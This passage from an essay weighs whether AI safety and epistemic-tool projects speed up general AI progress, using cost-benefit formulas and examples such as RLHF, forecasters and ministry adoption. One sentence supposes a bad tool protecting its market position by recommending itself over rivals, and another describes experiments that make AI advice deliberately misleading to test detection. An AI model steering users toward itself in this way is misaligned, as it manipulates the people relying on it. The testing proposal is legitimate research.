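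The effort formula λsD gives the total as an amount of time. If λ is 0.5 and B is 10%, all safety researchers together bring the threshold date forward by between 4 hours and 2 days for every year they work. If B is 100%, the range is 2 to 18 days. On the lower figures, if every safety researcher held back, they would gain very little time and a lot of safety research would be lost, so "we are too few" is a good answer for ordinary projects.

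The answer is much weaker for exceptional projects. Christiano guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. If the whole safety field speeds up AI by 4 hours a year, it would need roughly 20 years to do as much, though AI research was much smaller when he did that work. A rule that applied only to the few projects with a serious chance of producing something like RLHF could therefore prevent more acceleration than restraint in all the others. It would also disrupt less research, because most safety researchers could carry on as before.

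Safety researchers may be only 1% of the AI field and still make up most of the teams working on a neglected problem, so their joint restraint could matter there. If nine of the ten teams looking for a way to train calibration are safety groups, then on the earlier assumptions the method would arrive 1.8 years later if all nine held back, but only eight days later if just one did. The real delay from all nine holding back might be shorter, since commercial teams could start looking once their customers asked for better-calibrated models.

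## If the capability comes anyway, does the benefit come anyway too?

If a safety group can show that its method was coming anyway, it can answer the charge that it sped up AI. But it has then also shown that people would have had the method without the group's work, which makes it hard to say what good that work did.

A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was "net-neutral" if other people would have developed it regardless. If they wouldn't have, the commenter thought his work did more harm than good, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that if nobody else would have done the work, it had a downside, which one has to compare with its benefits. If somebody else would have done it later, he said, it still had an effect, because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He thinks this is the main effect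 of most work in science and engineering.

Christiano compared the commenter's argument to saying that scaling up language models makes no difference to AGI, since people would have scaled them up anyway for other reasons. The comparison is fair, but it also helps his critics, because anyone who says it matters that a safety method arrived months early has to accept that it also matters if more capable AI arrives months early. Christiano accepts this, since he doesn't claim that his own work had no effect on that timing.

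A project can also do good by getting a capability built "in a different way", even if it arrives on the same date. Christiano, for example, wanted developers to use a method that lets them change what they reward, instead of less flexible tricks. Or suppose a company is about to release a policy-analysis tool that gives only its conclusions, and a safety group persuades it to show the evidence too. The release date doesn't change, but users can now check what the tool tells them.

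### An earlier tool against earlier AI

For tools close to the core of AI progress, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose comparing the benefit of an earlier tool with the harm of earlier AI. Suppose a project brings its tool forward by *a* days and AI in general by *g* days. Having the tool a day earlier is worth B, and having AI in general a day earlier costs C. The project does more good than harm if

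a × B > g × C

If *a* is 60 days and *g* is half a day, the project is worth doing unless a day of general speed-up does more than 120 times as much harm as a day of having the tool does good. That break-even figure rises to about 5,000 if *g* is 17 minutes, the central estimate for a ten-person forecasting team, and falls to 20 if *g* is three days, the high estimate.

To illustrate a figure like 120, suppose the world is making 120 equally useful preparations for powerful AI, including this tool, and each is worth more the longer it is in place before the threshold date. The project gives the tool 59.5 extra days before that date and takes half a day from each of the other 119. Those losses total 59.5 days and cancel the gain. If fewer preparations depend on the time, the project helps overall.

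Nobody has measured C or B. The commenter who estimated the combined effect of all safety researchers guessed that speeding up AI by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. If one tool is worth a hundredth as much as all safety research, C is 1,000 times B. The project with a *g* of half a day then does more harm than good, while the one with a *g* of 17 minutes passes easily. Either guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a builder should want the benefit to exceed the harm by a wide margin.

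The condition also shows why the replacement argument fails. If somebody else would have built the tool at the same time, *g* is zero, but so is *a*, and the team could have spent the year on something useful. A builder needs a reason for *g* to be small that doesn't also make *a* small.

The claim that "my share is tiny" can provide one. Suppose ten people need a year to build a tool for analysing treaties, and another ten join them at the start. If λ is 0.5, the team works 41% faster and finishes after eight and a half months, so *a* is about 107 days. The newcomers are half of the team but only 0.01% of a field of 100,000. Even if their work helps AI in general as much as the average researcher's, they bring the threshold date forward by only 19 minutes in that time.

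Making more progress on safety than on capabilities may still not be enough. Some safety researchers accept one unit of capabilities progress for two units of safety progress, but *a note about differential technological development* argues that some safety work has to happen in sequence, while other work can be done by many people at once, and that we will run out of time for the sequential work. If so, C is high, and B is low for a tool that only helps people do more of the work they could already divide among themselves.

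An epistemic tool might help with the sequential work, for instance by showing researchers early that a plan will fail. It might even delay the threshold date. If a forecasting tool had a 1% chance of persuading all frontier developers to pause for a week, and the pause moved the threshold date back by a week, the average delay would be about 100 minutes, roughly six times the forecasting team's speed-up. But a forecast that made developers feel safer could have the opposite effect, so a team shouldn't subtract those minutes from its speed-up without good evidence.

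### When the market catches up

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain in their second appendix why *a* is often smaller than builders expect. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also respond to a safety group's work by doing less themselves, so that the tool is soon no further along than it would have been. Later, automation may let anyone repeat the group's work at almost no cost. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still think a useful head start is possible, because the market may need a year or two to adjust and some applications offer companies little reward. They also expect AI to take longer to automate work that needs human participants or biological experiments.

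The market's response can raise *g* as well as lower *a*. Suppose a company was about to put ten engineers on a forecaster, but moves them to its general models because a safety group is building one. The forecaster arrives on the same day as before, so *a* is zero. If work on forecasting helps AI in general a tenth as much as the average researcher's work, the field gains the equivalent of ten average researchers, or 26 minutes for every year the engineers stay on the general models. The commenter's dilemma therefore makes replaceable work look better than it is, because even if the builders are right that their tool is coming anyway, their work can do a little harm and no good.

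Work can also become irrelevant before anyone benefits from it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete. RLHF is a milder example, since Christiano spent much of his head start waiting for models large enough for the methods he wanted to try next.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or working on things that outlast a particular model. They would generally choose a high-quality dataset over scaffolding written for one system.

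### Arriving before a decision

So far B has been the same every day, but a tool is worth far more just before someone needs it. Forethought argues that small speed-ups matter most while AI is advancing quickly, because a few months can then separate systems of very different ability and change which capability comes first. One tool Forethought proposes would stop people from synthesising new pandemic viruses. It would do much more good if laboratories had it even a week before AI could help design such a virus.

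An epistemic tool may need to arrive before a particular decision, such as whether a government lets AI systems run their own research unsupervised. If the tool would have arrived 30 days after the decision, speeding it up by 60 days gets it there 30 days before. But a tool that would have been 90 days late still arrives 30 days too late to help with that decision. If the tool's original arrival date is equally likely to fall anywhere from a year before the decision to a year after, there is about an 8% chance that a 60-day speedup gets it there in time when it would otherwise have been late.

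The general speed-up may also bring the decision forward. The tool would then gain *a* minus *g* days on the decision, so a project that advanced its tool by 60 days and AI by ten would still gain 50 days. But this makes the ordering argument look stronger than it is, because every other preparation would lose ten days, and some might miss their own deadlines.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that a boost can be vital at a crucial time even if it soon disappears, but a team rarely knows when that time will be. Suppose a tool arrives 60 days before the market's equivalent, and a decision it could inform is equally likely to fall on any day in the next three years. The chance that the decision falls within those 60 days is only 5.5%. A team that kept improving its tool to stay 60 days ahead would be ready whenever the decision came. At 17 minutes a year, three years of this would bring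 the threshold date forward by 51 minutes, which seems acceptable if the decision is important and the decision-makers use the tool.

### Getting a tool into use

People may not use a capability even if it exists. Forethought lists several obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as a poor interface, a lack of trust in the supplier, or the absence of a privacy system that would let cautious organisations share their data. Removing these obstacles can bring the benefit sooner without improving any model.

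Suppose a general model becomes good enough to analyse draft treaties in March. A ministry needs eight months to check its security, train staff and agree on who may use it. If the ministry begins preparing in March, it can use the model in November. If a safety group helps it prepare beforehand, it can use the model in March, so *a* is about 245 days. The developer releases the model on the same day in both cases. The coming-anyway reply supports this project, because preparing the ministry is only useful if someone else builds the model, and the case for the work gets stronger as that becomes more certain.

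*g* isn't quite zero, because the ministry starts paying the developer earlier. A thousand subscriptions at $200 a month cost $1.6 million over the eight months. If the developer spends it all on AI and λ is 0.5, this brings the threshold date forward by about two minutes, based on Oliver's low estimate of $200 billion for AI investment in 2023. The weak point is more likely to be *a*, because the ministry might have prepared by itself, or it might spend months learning to use software that the next model makes unnecessary.

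Trust also takes time to earn. In his 2024 piece for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that using AI forecasters early would let them build up a record that later helps people decide whether to trust them. The same goes for the organisations that run them. More computing power doesn't shorten the wait, because nobody can check a prediction about next year until next year. Tests on past events are quicker, but they have the leakage problem and may be less convincing to a minister.

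A record is still of limited use, because it describes a particular model. When the builders replace that model, users have to decide how much of the record applies to the new one. An organisation that has published its mistakes for three years has shown a willingness to report them that doesn't depend on the model, though its customers may care more about the latest scores. A public record adds little to *g* unless it attracts investment, as other demonstrations do.

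Public bodies may also go without a capability that private firms already have. If a hedge fund keeps an excellent forecaster secret, *a* is zero for the fund but could be years for a parliament. Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at similar times, so that they can check one another. Giving these tools to the groups that would otherwise get them last is therefore one of the better ways to make *a* large. This needs no new capability, although a public release may still help developers behind the frontier.

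Finnveden expects working with governments to be slow, and tentatively suggests improving the tools elsewhere first. He is also keen on teams inside AI companies, partly because outsiders may eventually be unable to compete with the companies' own models. Such teams could help some of the people whose decisions matter most, but they would find it harder to keep *g* small. Their colleagues could use anything the teams learned about training, and an assistant that helps managers think through a risky release could also help researchers plan their next experiment.

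### Work that lasts

Finnveden worries that many improvements to epistemic tools will stop mattering within a couple of years. One reason is the "bitter lesson", named after an essay by Richard Sutton, that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Finnveden therefore expects future forecasters to drop the fixed steps that programmers wrote into the systems of 2024. The other reason is competition, and his advice is to "avoid building stuff that others will build better", such as general agents.

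This is good advice for making *a* larger. But a method that keeps improving as developers add computing power is also the kind of method that frontier developers want, so it may raise *g* by more. The figures below are illustrative, apart from the estimates of *g*, which use the assumptions already given:

| Project | Earlier benefit (*a*) | General speed-up (*g*) | Break-even ratio of C to B |
|---|---|---|---|
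| Prompts and software for a short-range forecaster | 60 days | 3 minutes | 29,000 |
| Preparing a ministry to use a general model | 245 days | 2 minutes | 170,000 |
| A lasting way to train judgement that also makes frontier models 1% more efficient to train | 365 days | 1.4 days | 260 |

The training method brings its benefit forward by six times as long as the prompts do, but its break-even figure is about 110 times lower. If C is 1,000 times B, the training method is the only one of the three that does more harm than good. A similar method that improved only calibration might pass easily, so durability is a problem only when the work also helps with other skills.

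In August 2024, Finnveden recommended using AI to write large numbers of forecasting questions and work out the answers. Chandak and colleagues did this in 2025, and by July 2026 Thinking Machines was training a general model on a large collection of real-world questions. The approach met his criterion of durability but did less well on his other criterion, because companies soon had their own reasons to pursue it and it became part of a general model. That model seems to have benefited mostly in calibration, so *g* was probably small, but *a* may have been only a few months.

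Another of his recommendations looks better on both counts. He wants experiments on which arguments, and which ways of dividing up a question, lead people towards the truth. He also suggests having a team make an AI's advice as misleading as possible, to see whether people notice. Researchers can later test an AI on old questions if its training data ends before the outcomes were known, but they can't easily find people who don't know what happened. So they have to run these experiments while the outcomes are still unknown, and a company with more computing power can't catch up by repeating them afterwards.

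Even here *g* depends on the results. Results that help officials recognise misleading advice do little for AI capabilities. But if the results show how to get reliable human judgements on questions nobody can check directly, developers could use those judgements to train models in strategy or research planning. A team would have to check whether its method also makes AI better at building dangerous technology.

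### When AI can build the tools

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Forethought published in April 2026, expects epistemic tools to become easy to build. In 2024, the main limit on these tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, Forethought was fairly confident that developers could make several very useful tools with existing models but hadn't done so. As AI takes over research and programming, anyone with enough computing power should be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard part will be getting people to trust the right tools, and making sure the tools lead towards the truth on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

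This limits *a* for projects that only build software. Suppose AI will be able to produce a given tool in a week from January 2028. A team that finishes one in January 2027 gains about a year, and a team that finishes in December 2027 gains about a month, however much the market would otherwise have neglected the tool. The eight months that a ministry needs to prepare may not shrink as building time does, since much of it goes on meetings, training and approval. The advantage of working on adoption should therefore grow as building gets faster.

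Automation affects *g* in both directions. If a developer uses its existing chips to build epistemic tools, it can't use them at the same time to improve its next general model, so general progress may slow slightly. But Forethought also wants AI companies, governments and large donors to want more of this work. If they buy extra chips for it, they increase spending on AI, and they can later use those chips for something else.

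Forethought thinks early tools could keep their users for a long time, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. A bad tool could even protect its position by recommending itself over its rivals. If this is right, a lead of a few months could determine what people rely on for years, and *a* would greatly understate the value of that lead. But Forethought gives no measurements of how long such trust lasts. OpenRouter's customers switched to Chinese models in large numbers within 18 months, which suggests that some users leave quickly when they find something cheaper. Ministries and newspapers may be more loyal, but nobody has shown that they are.

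B can also be negative. If a tool is persuasive but subtly wrong, people who trust it early make bad decisions sooner, and no value of *a* can justify the project. Forethought worries about this most in philosophy and other conceptual research. It recommends open systems that outsiders can audit, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of other people's tools. This would cost less than building rival products and might push larger companies to make their tools more reliable. Evaluations could help even if every tool was coming anyway, because they would affect which tools people chose.

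Some of the preparation Forethought recommends also has to happen at human speed. Someone can start collecting examples of wise decisions now if people will want to train AI on them later. A research group that hopes to automate its work can record its internal discussions, which it can't recreate once everyone has forgotten them. Such records could give a large *a*, but their effect on *g* depends on the subject. A model would learn little about building AI from treaty lawyers' discussions but might learn a lot from those of machine-learning researchers.

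The riskiest suggestion is to design a self-play loop, in which an AI generates its own training tasks and gets better at finding the truth as it uses more computing power. Forethought thinks models may become able to benefit from the right loop before they are clever enough to invent it. That is a reason to expect a large *a*, since nobody might otherwise find the loop in time. But there is also reason to expect a large *g*, because a method that made AI steadily better at reasoning about uncertain questions would be useful for far more than advising governments, and a frontier developer with more chips could probably get more out of it than its designers.
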